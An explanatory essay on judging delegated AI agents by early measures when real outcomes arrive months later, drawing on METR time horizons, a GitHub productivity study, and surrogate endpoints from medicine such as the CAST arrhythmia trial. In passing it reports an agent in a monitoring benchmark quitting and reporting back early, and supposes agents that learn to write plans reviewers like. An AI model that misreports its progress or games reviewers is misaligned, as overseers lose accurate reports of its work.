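# Evaluating delegated AI work whose consequences appear months later

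## What is delegated, what is seen at once and what is seen later

A delegated agent is an AI system with authority to carry out a task or make a decision for someone. A hospital might let one arrange a patient's care after discharge, or a bank might let one approve loans. Whoever evaluates the agent usually starts with early measures, which can be checked when the work ends or soon after, such as whether tests pass, a reviewer approves a file or a candidate accepts an offer. The person who delegated the work mostly cares about delayed outcomes, such as whether the patient stays well or the borrower repays, which nobody can observe for weeks, months or sometimes years.

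Doctors prescribing drugs and banks making loans faced this difficulty long before AI, and most methods for learning about late results come from medicine, economics and statistics. AI agents add volume and turnover, since one agent can make thousands of decisions before the first result comes in, and its developer may have replaced it by then.

The table gives one example from each of four fields. In each case, the agent makes a decision, someone scores it, and other people and events later affect the result too. The delays are approximate and vary a good deal from one hospital, employer or agency to another.

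| Field | What the agent does | What an evaluator can score that day | What matters | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Arranges follow-up care for a patient leaving hospital | Plan matches the guidelines; a clinician approves it | Patient recovers without relapse or readmission | Weeks to a year |
| Hiring | Ranks applicants and makes an offer | Candidate accepts; recruiter likes the choice | New employee does the job well and stays | Six months to two years |
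| Finance | Approves or refuses a loan | File is complete; decision follows the bank's policy | Borrower repays | One year to several |
| Public administration | Decides a claim for a disability benefit | Decision meets the deadline and cites the right rules | Decision is correct and survives an appeal | Months to more than a year |

An agent's work can score perfectly when it is delivered and still turn out badly later. The benefits agent may cite the right rules and meet its deadline but misread a medical report, and nobody notices the mistake until the claimant appeals. The reverse also happens. A recruiter may dislike an agent's unusual choice of candidate, who then stays for ten years. An early measure that an evaluator uses in place of the delayed outcome is called a surrogate, a term from clinical trials.

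### Long tasks and late consequences

News about AI agents often concerns how long a task they can manage, and readers can easily take this for evidence about long-run results. The best-known figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

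P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance of success is one half. This is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

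*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* cites METR's measurements to put the time horizon of frontier models at more than sixteen hours in 2026, although METR cautions that its task suite cannot measure reliably beyond that point. Sixteen hours refers to the time skilled humans would need for the work, or two full working days. It is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, so even a long task can be scored as soon as it ends. The score does not reflect whether the code still works six months later or whether anybody wanted it.

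An automatic score can overstate the quality of work even when the work has just been delivered. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole than when it scored them automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The article also reports that METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for this work, while models a year ago were clearly below it. Expert judgement is better evidence than an automatic check for work like this, but it is still an early measure because the experts give it before anyone has used the design.

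In some tasks, the agent itself has to wait. Maldaner and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent watches a simulated website until a particular event happens, such as a post reaching 100 likes or a share price rising by 10%. Events follow a script lasting 10 minutes, or 40 when the researchers slow it down. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. One version of GPT-5.4 failed 30% of these, in some cases by reporting back early that it had found nothing. An evaluator can check whether the agent succeeded by querying the site's database as soon as the run ends. The evaluator of a lending agent has to wait years, even though the agent finishes in seconds.

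### How an effect can shrink along the chain

Software development has unusually good data on what happens between an early measure and the result people care about. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, before and after they adopted AI tools. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take an assignment and work on it alone.

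The researchers estimated an effect for each generation and added them up. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level. Commits, which are saved sets of changes and the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%. Pull requests, which are proposed changes for others to review, rose by about 150%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, by only 30%. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an account of the study for MIT Sloan, reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

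Why would a seventeenfold rise end up as 30%? Demirer and colleagues point to the people in between. Someone has to review the code, merge it and prepare the release, and these people have no more hours than before. The researchers model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. If human effort stays fixed and X is the factor by which the previous stage's output has grown, their best-fitting values give

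Y = (0.75 · X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

for growth at the next stage. However large X becomes, Y never passes 1.59: unlimited code would raise the next stage by at most 59%. Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.3-fold. Five passes through the formula, one for each later stage, turn that into a rise of about 9% in releases, and the measured rise was 10%. The match is not an independent test, because the team chose the two constants to fit these very figures. For agents the formula predicts too little growth at several middle stages, probably because agents also do part of the work there, and the gap between code and releases may narrow as they take over more of it.

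The study has a gap on delegated work because its 30% figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. The figure consists of 10 points from autocomplete and 20 from interactive agents. The study also shows an effect getting smaller, not reversing. Three months of app use is still a fairly early measure, since new apps need time to find an audience, and the researchers could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or merely undiscovered.

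### What would have happened without the agent

All these percentages depend on a comparison between what happened with the agent and what would have happened without it. The difference is the agent's treatment effect. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient or loan, so evaluators compare groups, and the comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with. The most dependable way to make them alike is randomisation, which means letting chance decide which cases get the agent.

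Suppose a hospital has an AI agent that arranges follow-up care. The hospital randomly assigns 500 of its next 1,000 discharged patients to the agent, and staff look after the other 500, the holdout group, as usual. Within 90 days, 60 of the agent's patients (12%) return to hospital, compared with 75 of the holdout group (15%). The estimated treatment effect is a 3 percentage point reduction in the share of patients who return.

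Luck could account for some of that, since a few more frail patients may have landed in one group than in the other. A confidence interval puts a size on the luck. It is a range around the estimate, and someone who ran many such experiments and calculated a 95% interval for each would find that about 95 in 100 contained the true effect. The hospital first needs the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces:

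√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, here from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 1.2, so the agent may be a real help, have no effect or do slight harm. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients. With 4,000 patients and the same percentages, it would run from a fall of 5.1 points to a fall of 0.9, which excludes zero.

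Managers also have to keep the holdout group until the delayed results appear. If they like the first month's figures and move everyone to the agent on day 30, they will have no group without the agent to compare against at day 90.

Even early measures have wide confidence intervals in real experiments. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a random subset of their developers an AI assistant that completes code. The trials covered 4,867 developers and measured finished tasks, which a company can count every week. Developers with the assistant finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

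Developers in the GitHub study chose when to adopt a tool, so the study was not randomised. Demirer and colleagues matched each of them with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They went back a year because developers who seem to work without AI today may be using it privately. A matched comparison can come close to an experiment, but it depends on the researchers having thought of every way the two groups differ.

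### Four obstacles that delay creates

A bank that uses an AI agent to make lending decisions has to wait two years for two-year default rates. It keeps lending in the meantime, and any fault in the agent's judgement affects those loans too. A benefits agent that decides 200 claims each working day will have decided about 25,000 before the first appeal rulings arrive six months later.

Some outcomes are also missing. Patients move away, employees leave for reasons unrelated to the job, and some cases are too recent. Statisticians call an outcome censored when follow-up has not yet lasted long enough to reveal it. When a lender refuses an applicant, no one learns whether that applicant would have repaid the loan, which is known as the problem of selective labels. The GitHub data similarly cover fewer developers at later stages. The calculation includes only developers who were already producing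 the output it counts, and of the 17,346 adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the analysis of commits, only 2,800 could be included in the analysis of releases. The figure for releases therefore describes a smaller group who were already publishing software.

The longer the wait, the more chance and other causes can affect the outcome. A recession raises defaults no matter who approved the loans. Randomisation spreads such shocks evenly across both groups, though they still add noise. Without it, an outside cause can be mistaken for an effect of the agent. To check their method, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI. In the first week after subscribing, developers' commits rose by 137% relative to those of matched developers, presumably because people subscribe when they are about to be busy. The increase soon disappeared,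 but anyone who had stopped measuring after a week would have credited the subscription with more than doubling output. Chance can also obscure effects on later outcomes. For OpenAI's Codex used interactively, the estimated effect on commits was 94%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The estimated effect on releases was 0.2%, with a standard error of 4.3 points, so the data fit an 8% fall in releases about as well as an 8% rise.

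The fourth obstacle is that the agent changes in the meantime. Among all adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits was 186% in the first ten weeks, 140% in the next ten and 199% in the ten after that. To find out why the gain recovered, the researchers looked at people who had adopted the tool within three weeks of its release. Their gains stabilized while Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1 models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. GitHub's autocomplete ran on the same model throughout its 2022 study period, and its gains did not rise a second time. Better models are therefore a likelier explanation than developers' practice, and an average over all thirty weeks would not describe any single version of Claude Code.

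This problem gets worse as the delay grows. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the length of task that frontier models could complete doubling every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year if the pace held. How much more capable that makes a model depends on its starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Whether the gain in capability is large or small, a hospital that waits a year for its readmission figures will probably have stopped using the agent whose work they reflect.

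## When an early measure can replace a late outcome in clinical trials

A hospital that cannot wait a year for readmission figures will have to judge its AI agent by a surrogate, an earlier measure used in place of the final outcome. In drug research, a trial that waits for deaths may need thousands of patients and several years, while a blood test or heart recording can show a response in weeks. Much of what researchers know about when a surrogate is safe to use goes back to a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

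### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly. According to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors presumed that most sudden deaths came from arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. They also knew that patients whose hearts produced many premature beats were more likely to die. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, adds that this was true whether the patient's heart pumped well or badly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the premature beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths.

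There were some reasons to doubt that suppressing premature beats would prevent deaths. Beta-blockers, an older class of heart drug, had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they have several effects besides steadying the heart's rhythm. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit, but most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent premature beats, so they did not rule out a benefit. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which had encouraging results on suppression but was far too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths.

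The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved encainide and flecainide for dangerous arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. According to Maloney, the drugs had also become extremely popular for suppressing harmless premature beats, and the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

The full trial began in June 1987. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients had to have at least six premature beats an hour and a limited ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The limit was 55% for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40% for the rest. Before randomisation, doctors openly gave each patient the drugs and adjusted the dose. Patients continued only if a drug cut their premature beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats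 by at least 90%. They were then randomly assigned to stay on the active drug or take a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered the dose-finding phase and 1,727 (75%) qualified. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already had a good result on the surrogate.

In April 1989 the safety monitoring board reviewed the deaths. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), or one additional death for about every 22 people treated. The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the organisers stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals from the final analysis, 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, which divide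 as follows.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped they would prevent. Non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched carefully for side effects would have seen nothing unusual. The investigators could not explain the additional deaths.

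The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, against placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they added a placebo group to the dose-finding phase. In the original trial, every patient had taken an active drug during those first weeks, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were causing deaths in that period. This time they found more cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine than on placebo, and they ended that trial early as well.

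### Prentice's condition

In the same month that the two drugs were stopped, a statistician at a cancer research centre in Seattle published a definition of what a surrogate has to do. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked that a test for whether the treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it changes the true outcome. To make this something researchers can check, write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. The central requirement is then

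P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

This condition means that once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a patient received does not help you predict the outcome. Prentice stated the same idea for the death rate at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then. He also required that the surrogate predict the outcome and that the treatment's effects on the surrogate not cancel out on average.

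Correlation is much weaker than Prentice's condition. It means that, among patients on the same treatment, those with fewer premature beats tend to live longer. Prentice's condition requires that a patient whose beats are suppressed by a drug have the same prospects as a patient who has equally few without it. Data on untreated patients cannot establish this, because the drug may affect the heart in other ways.

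Prentice gave several examples of how demanding this is. Tumour shrinkage can replace survival in a comparison of cancer treatments only if the treatments do not differ in life-threatening side effects, which cause deaths that tumour shrinkage does not reflect. To count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths in a trial of breast screening, researchers would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying, yet narrowly enough that women with one had an equally poor prognosis whether or not they had been screened.

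A measure also meets the condition only for particular comparisons of treatments. Prentice noted that blood pressure may serve as a substitute outcome when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but be useless when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

The same check applies to a delegated agent. Suppose a hospital uses a clinician's rating of the discharge plan as a surrogate for readmission. Prentice's condition requires that patients with equally rated plans be readmitted at the same rate whether the agent or a nurse wrote the plan. If nurses notice when a patient sounds breathless on a follow-up call and the agent does not, the condition fails, even if ratings predicted readmission well when nurses did all the work.

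### How a better surrogate can go with more deaths

With a few invented numbers it is easy to see how bad the error can get. Suppose that half of the patients on placebo have their premature beats suppressed, through natural variation. Of these, 4% die within the year, compared with 8% of the others, so the overall death rate is 6%. A new drug raises the share with suppressed beats to 80%. Anyone relying on the surrogate would predict

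0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 8% = 4.8%

and expect the drug to prevent a fifth of all deaths. But suppose the drug also has a direct toxic effect that adds 3 percentage points to every patient's risk.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with suppressed beats | 50% | 80% |
| Deaths among suppressed patients | 4% | 7% |
| Deaths among other patients | 8% | 11% |
| Deaths overall | 6% | 7.8% |

The drug raises the death rate from 6% to 7.8%, even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with better survival. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the arrhythmia drugs as a notable real example.

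Even a small direct harm can outweigh the benefit. Suppression lowers the death rate by 1.2 points here, so any toxic effect above 1.2 points means the drug increases deaths overall. Studying the drug group alone would not reveal this, because suppressed patients on the drug die less often than unsuppressed ones (7% against 11%), which seems to confirm that suppression is protecting them. The problem shows up only in a comparison across the rows of the table (7% with 4%, and 11% with 8%), which requires waiting for deaths in both groups.

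Prentice's condition rules out direct benefits along with direct harms, which is more than a cautious regulator needs. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out a weaker set of requirements, taken from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. If higher values of both S and Y are better, three things together exclude the paradox:

- within each treatment group, patients with a higher S have a better chance of a high Y;
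- the treatment shifts S upwards, or at least never downwards, across its whole range;
- among patients with the same value of S, the treated do no worse than the untreated.

The invented drug meets the first two requirements but fails the third. An evaluator can check the first for the untreated group using old records, and the second using early data alone. The third concerns late outcomes under the new treatment, which the surrogate was meant to replace. Someone therefore has to argue for it from knowledge of how the treatment works or from experience with similar treatments.

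### A hidden common cause

The paradox can also occur when a treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes how this might happen at a streaming service. The company wants to know whether a change to its app will keep subscribers, and uses their activity in the first weeks as a surrogate. Having more free time leads people to watch more and makes them less likely to cancel. The company does not observe free time, so free time is a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome.

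The paper gives no figures for this example, so the ones here are invented. Of 2,000 subscribers, half have plenty of free time and half are busy. Among those with free time, 96% of active users and 95% of inactive users stay, so activity hardly matters. Among busy subscribers, 70% of active users and 40% of inactive users stay. The change makes the app more appealing to subscribers with free time and slightly more annoying to busy ones.

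| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Active, of 1,000 with free time | 600 | 900 |
| Active, of 1,000 busy people | 300 | 200 |
| Active in total | 900 | 1,100 |
| Subscribers who stay | 1,446 | 1,419 |

An analyst who cannot observe users' free time finds that, without the change, 87% of active users and 60% of inactive users stay. With 1,100 users active after the change, these rates predict that 1,501 subscribers will stay. Only 1,419 do, 27 fewer than before the change. The change increased activity among people who would have stayed anyway, but reduced it among some people whose activity made them more likely to stay.

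In this example, activity helps retain people in both groups, so the analyst is right to treat it as a cause of retention. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a treatment can have a positive causal effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate a positive causal effect on the outcome, while the treatment's effect on the outcome is negative. This reversal is an extreme case. Bibaut and colleagues expect that a common cause like free time will more often only lead the company to overestimate the long-term benefit.

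Randomising who gets the new app does not remove the difficulty, because the company can't also randomise who becomes active. Prentice's condition fails here too, even though the change affects retention only through activity. Among active users, 91% of those with the change stay, compared with 87% of those without it. Among inactive users, the figures are 46% and 60%. The change altered which users are active, so users with the same activity are no longer similar across the two groups.

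Delegated agents seem quite vulnerable to this problem. A customer-service agent might raise its average rating by delighting people with simple questions, who would have remained customers anyway, while giving slightly worse help to people with complicated problems, who then leave.

### Validation across many trials

Neither correlation nor a single trial can settle whether a surrogate is good, so medical researchers usually look at many past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They check whether the treatments that had larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) worked out the standard method in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*.

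They were motivated partly by the difficulty of checking a surrogate within one trial. A researcher can test whether the treatment still affects the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate, but a small trial may miss a remaining effect. Another option was to calculate the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. In two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer this came out at 134%, which is hard to interpret because a proportion should not exceed 100%.

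The method of Buyse and colleagues starts from two equations for patient j in trial i:

S_ij = a_i + α_i · Z_ij + e_ij

Y_ij = b_i + β_i · Z_ij + u_ij

Z is 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the others. The treatment's effect in trial i is α_i on the surrogate and β_i on the outcome, and e and u are what remains of each patient's results once the trial and treatment are accounted for. There are then two separate associations to measure, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

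- The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between e and u. It shows whether a patient who does unusually well on the surrogate also does unusually well on the outcome.
- The trial-level R² shows how much of the variation in β_i across trials can be predicted from the surrogate results, chiefly α_i. A high value means that an effect on the surrogate is a good guide to the effect on the outcome.

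A doctor advising one patient needs the individual-level association, while a regulator deciding on a new drug, or a hospital deciding on a new agent, needs the trial-level one. The individual-level association can be strong even when the trial-level one is weak. Suppose ten trials each test a different arrhythmia drug. In each trial, patients with suppressed beats live longer, but the drugs that suppress the most beats are not the ones that save the most lives.

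Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, applied the method to several diseases. They had few trials for each disease, so they mostly treated each hospital or doctor within a trial as a small trial of its own.

| Disease | Surrogate | Outcome | Trial-level R² | Individual-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies | Survival | 0.94 | 0.89 |
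| Advanced colorectal cancer | Time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies | Survival | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macular degeneration, a loss of sight | Change in sight at six months | Change in sight at one year | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Schizophrenia | Symptom score | Doctor's overall rating | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The same surrogate does very well in one cancer and poorly in another. Even the good result in ovarian cancer is of limited use, because the disease may take years to progress and patients then usually die within months, so waiting for progression saves little time. For macular degeneration, the surrogate is the same outcome measured six months earlier, yet Molenberghs and colleagues judged it an unsatisfactory replacement. It is therefore probably worth checking whether a 30-day readmission rate can replace the one-year rate before relying on it.

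Opinions differ on how high the trial-level R² has to be. In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) reviewed how regulators and health insurers use surrogates and found only one agency with numerical cut-offs, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, and not valid if it is 0.49 or less. The ovarian surrogate passes, with an interval starting at 0.91, but the colorectal one fails, with an interval starting at 0.41.

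A high R² is not sufficient either. Suppose the invented arrhythmia drug belongs to a family of drugs that all carry the same 3 points of direct harm. A drug that suppresses beats in 80% of patients has a death rate of 7.8%, and one that suppresses them in everybody has a death rate of 7%. R² would be high because better suppression reliably goes with fewer deaths, yet every drug in the family is worse than placebo. This is why some researchers also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets them conclude the outcome will improve at all. Here, each additional 10 points of suppression lowers the death rate by 0.4 points, so a drug would need to raise suppression by more than 75 points to make up for the harm, which is impossible because suppression starts at 50%.

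*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses a worse possibility, in which the toxic effect grows along with the benefit. In the invented example, 0.4 points of additional harm for each 10 points of suppression would cancel the benefit, and the surrogate would give no information about which drug is better.

A surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another because the validation trials reveal the typical side effects of the drugs tested, and a new class has its own. If someone had validated suppression of premature beats on beta-blockers alone, they might well have found that it was associated with fewer deaths, but they would have learned nothing about encainide. The evidence scale that Weir and Taylor recommend accounts for this. Its lowest level is biological plausibility, and its middle level is a correlation across patients. The highest level requires randomised evidence,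 from trials in the same disease and the same class of treatment, that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. In 1987, suppression of premature beats was supported only by plausibility and correlation.

A finding of harm in one group of patients doesn't necessarily apply to another, either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have wrongly applied the arrhythmia trial's warning about heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there is little direct evidence.

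For AI agents, the nearest thing to a drug class is probably a model together with its tools and instructions. A hospital group that had run randomised trials of ten discharge agents could check whether the agents with the best-rated plans also prevented the most readmissions. Few organisations are likely to have such a record, and even then an eleventh agent might run on a new model that fails in new ways, or that has learned in training to write plans reviewers like. A surrogate index, which combines several early measures, can cover more of the paths from treatment to outcome, but it also has to predict the outcome for new treatments.

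### Approving drugs before the outcome is known

Regulators have to decide what to do when a drug improves a surrogate but no one yet knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness after showing an effect on a surrogate, if the drug offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company is then expected to confirm the benefit in later trials.

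The case for relying on an early measure is strongest where people are dying and have no alternative. AIDS patients in 1992 could not wait years for survival data. HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, responds to treatment within weeks, and drugs that kept it low did prolong lives. There was good biological reason to use it as a surrogate, because the virus causes the disease and is the main cause of the deaths that follow. Premature heartbeats, by contrast, were more like a sign of a damaged heart. Another argument applies to rare diseases, which may never have enough patients for a large trial.

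Insisting on final outcomes can also distort research. Bibaut and colleagues cite work on cancer drugs by Budish and others, which found that scientists favour treatments whose effects they can measure quickly. If companies had to show that every drug prolongs survival, they might neglect early-stage cancers, where trials take a long time because patients live for many years. A good surrogate would make such research worthwhile.

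Critics mostly accept the AIDS case and object to how far the practice has spread. Weir and Taylor collect the figures. Between 1992 and 2019 the FDA authorised cancer drugs on the basis of surrogates 194 times, and only 89 of these authorisations (46%) went through the accelerated route. The rest were regular approvals, which do not carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial. Across all diseases, trials with a surrogate as their main outcome were the only basis for 91 of 206 approved uses of new drugs between 2005 and 2012. In 2018, 43 of the 59 drugs that the FDA licensed had some form of expedited approval, including drugs for gout and high blood pressure, which are neither immediately life-threatening nor short of treatments. (Expedited approval is a wider category, and can simply mean a faster review.)

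The evidence that these surrogates predict survival was often thin. Researchers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of the cancer authorisations. The correlation was poor (0.7 or below) for another 16% and consistently high (0.85 or above) for only 5%. The rest had medium or mixed results. A correlation may exist for some of the 61%, even though no one had documented it. Still, an undocumented correlation is an uncomfortable basis for treating people with toxic drugs, and these authorisations show that regulators have not required surrogates to be validated before they are used.

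Trials that use surrogates also tend to report better results. In a comparison of 185 randomised trials in leading medical journals, 62% of those using a surrogate reported a positive effect, against 37% of those using an outcome that matters directly to patients. Estimated effects were also 28 to 48% larger on average in the surrogate trials. The two sets of trials tested different treatments, so some of the gap may reflect what researchers chose to study. But we would also expect a gap if treatments improve surrogates more than final outcomes, much as AI tools produced large gains in code but small gains in released software.

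Confirmatory trials are therefore important, but they can be late or never happen. Once a drug is on the market, patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo in a trial, and the company selling it has little reason to hurry. The arrhythmia trial was in effect a confirmatory trial, run with public money after two of its drugs were in wide use. Without it, many doctors would have kept prescribing them. Weir and Taylor would still let regulators use surrogates, but they want more approvals to be conditional, with the regulator reassessing each treatment once trials have measured the outcomes that matter to patients.

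An organisation that deploys an AI agent on the strength of early measures could adopt the same rule, and more cheaply than a drug company. It can keep a holdout group from the first day, so the confirmatory trial starts when the agent does and needs no later recruitment. The hard part is to agree, before cutting the staff who could take the work back, what result would lead the organisation to withdraw the agent.

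Readers of a trial also need to know when its main result concerns a surrogate. In 2024, researchers published two additions to the checklists that medical journals use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers the plan written before a trial, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers the published results. Both summarise methods of validation and describe Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A checklist can't make a weak surrogate valid, but authors who have to name the surrogate and cite the evidence for it will find it harder to present a reduction in irregular heartbeats as proof that a drug saves lives.

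## Predicting long-run effects from short experiments

Two weeks after a company gives some of its customers a new AI support agent, it will have many early measures, and some may improve while others worsen. For example, the agent may resolve more requests, but more customers may have to write in again. The company mostly wants to know how many of these customers will still be with it in a year, so it needs to weight each measure by how well it predicts that. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) estimates these weights from past data.

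A surrogate index predicts the delayed outcome from several early measures. It requires two sets of data. Records of earlier customers contain the early measures and the delayed outcome, which is whether they stayed. Data from the new experiment contain the early measures and show which customers got the agent, but don't yet show which customers will stay.

### How the index works

An analyst goes through three steps:

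1. Use the past records to fit a formula that predicts the delayed outcome from the early measures and from relevant background facts, such as how long someone has been a customer.
2. Apply the formula to every customer in both arms of the new experiment.
3. Take the average prediction for customers with the agent and subtract the average for those without it.

In symbols, S stands for the early measures, X for the background facts and Y for the delayed outcome, while Z is 1 for customers with the agent and 0 for the others. E means an average over the cases described after the bar. The surrogate index is

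μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], calculated from the past records

and in a randomised experiment the estimated long-run effect is

τ = E[μ(S, X) | Z = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | Z = 0]

Suppose the company's past records give

retention = 0.50 + 0.20 × (share of requests resolved) − 0.30 × (share of repeat contacts)

and the two-week experiment gives the first two rows of this table.

| | Existing support | New agent |
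|---|---|---|
| Share of requests resolved | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share of repeat contacts | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Predicted retention | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The agent's resolution rate is 10 percentage points higher, but predicted retention is 1 point lower. This could happen if the agent closes requests too soon and customers have to come back. When the formula is a weighted sum, as it is here, the analyst can skip the individual predictions, multiply each weight by the agent's effect on that measure, and add the results: 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.10 = −0.01.

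The index can also be much more precise than a direct measurement. Suppose each arm has 10,000 customers who make one request each, and that resolution and repeat contact are unrelated. If the company waited a year and found the same 1-point fall in actual retention, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. The index's interval, available after two weeks, runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a fall of 0.6. It is narrower because customers leave for many reasons unrelated to support, and the index leaves out that variation. But it accounts only for chance in the experiment, and is valid only if the formula is right for the new agent.

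### The three assumptions

The method gives the true long-run effect only under three assumptions. The first is that the treatment is randomised or at least unconfounded, meaning that customers in the two arms with the same background facts would have done equally well on average if they had been treated the same way. This fails if managers send the agent the easy requests, because its customers will then look more satisfied even if its work is no better.

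Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures together. It fails if the agent affects retention in a way that none of them reflects. Suppose the agent sometimes quotes the wrong cancellation fee. The request counts as resolved, the customer does not write in again, and months later an unexpected bill arrives. If this drives away 2% of customers, retention truly falls by 3 points, but the index still estimates a fall of 1 point.

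Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible because a treatment may work in several ways. Smaller school classes, for example, might raise pupils' later earnings by improving their mathematics, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone would miss part of the effect. Using several measures also gives some protection against treatments that improve one measure and little else. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were more likely to buy, so an index based on clicks alone would predict that clickbait raises sales. Adding the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

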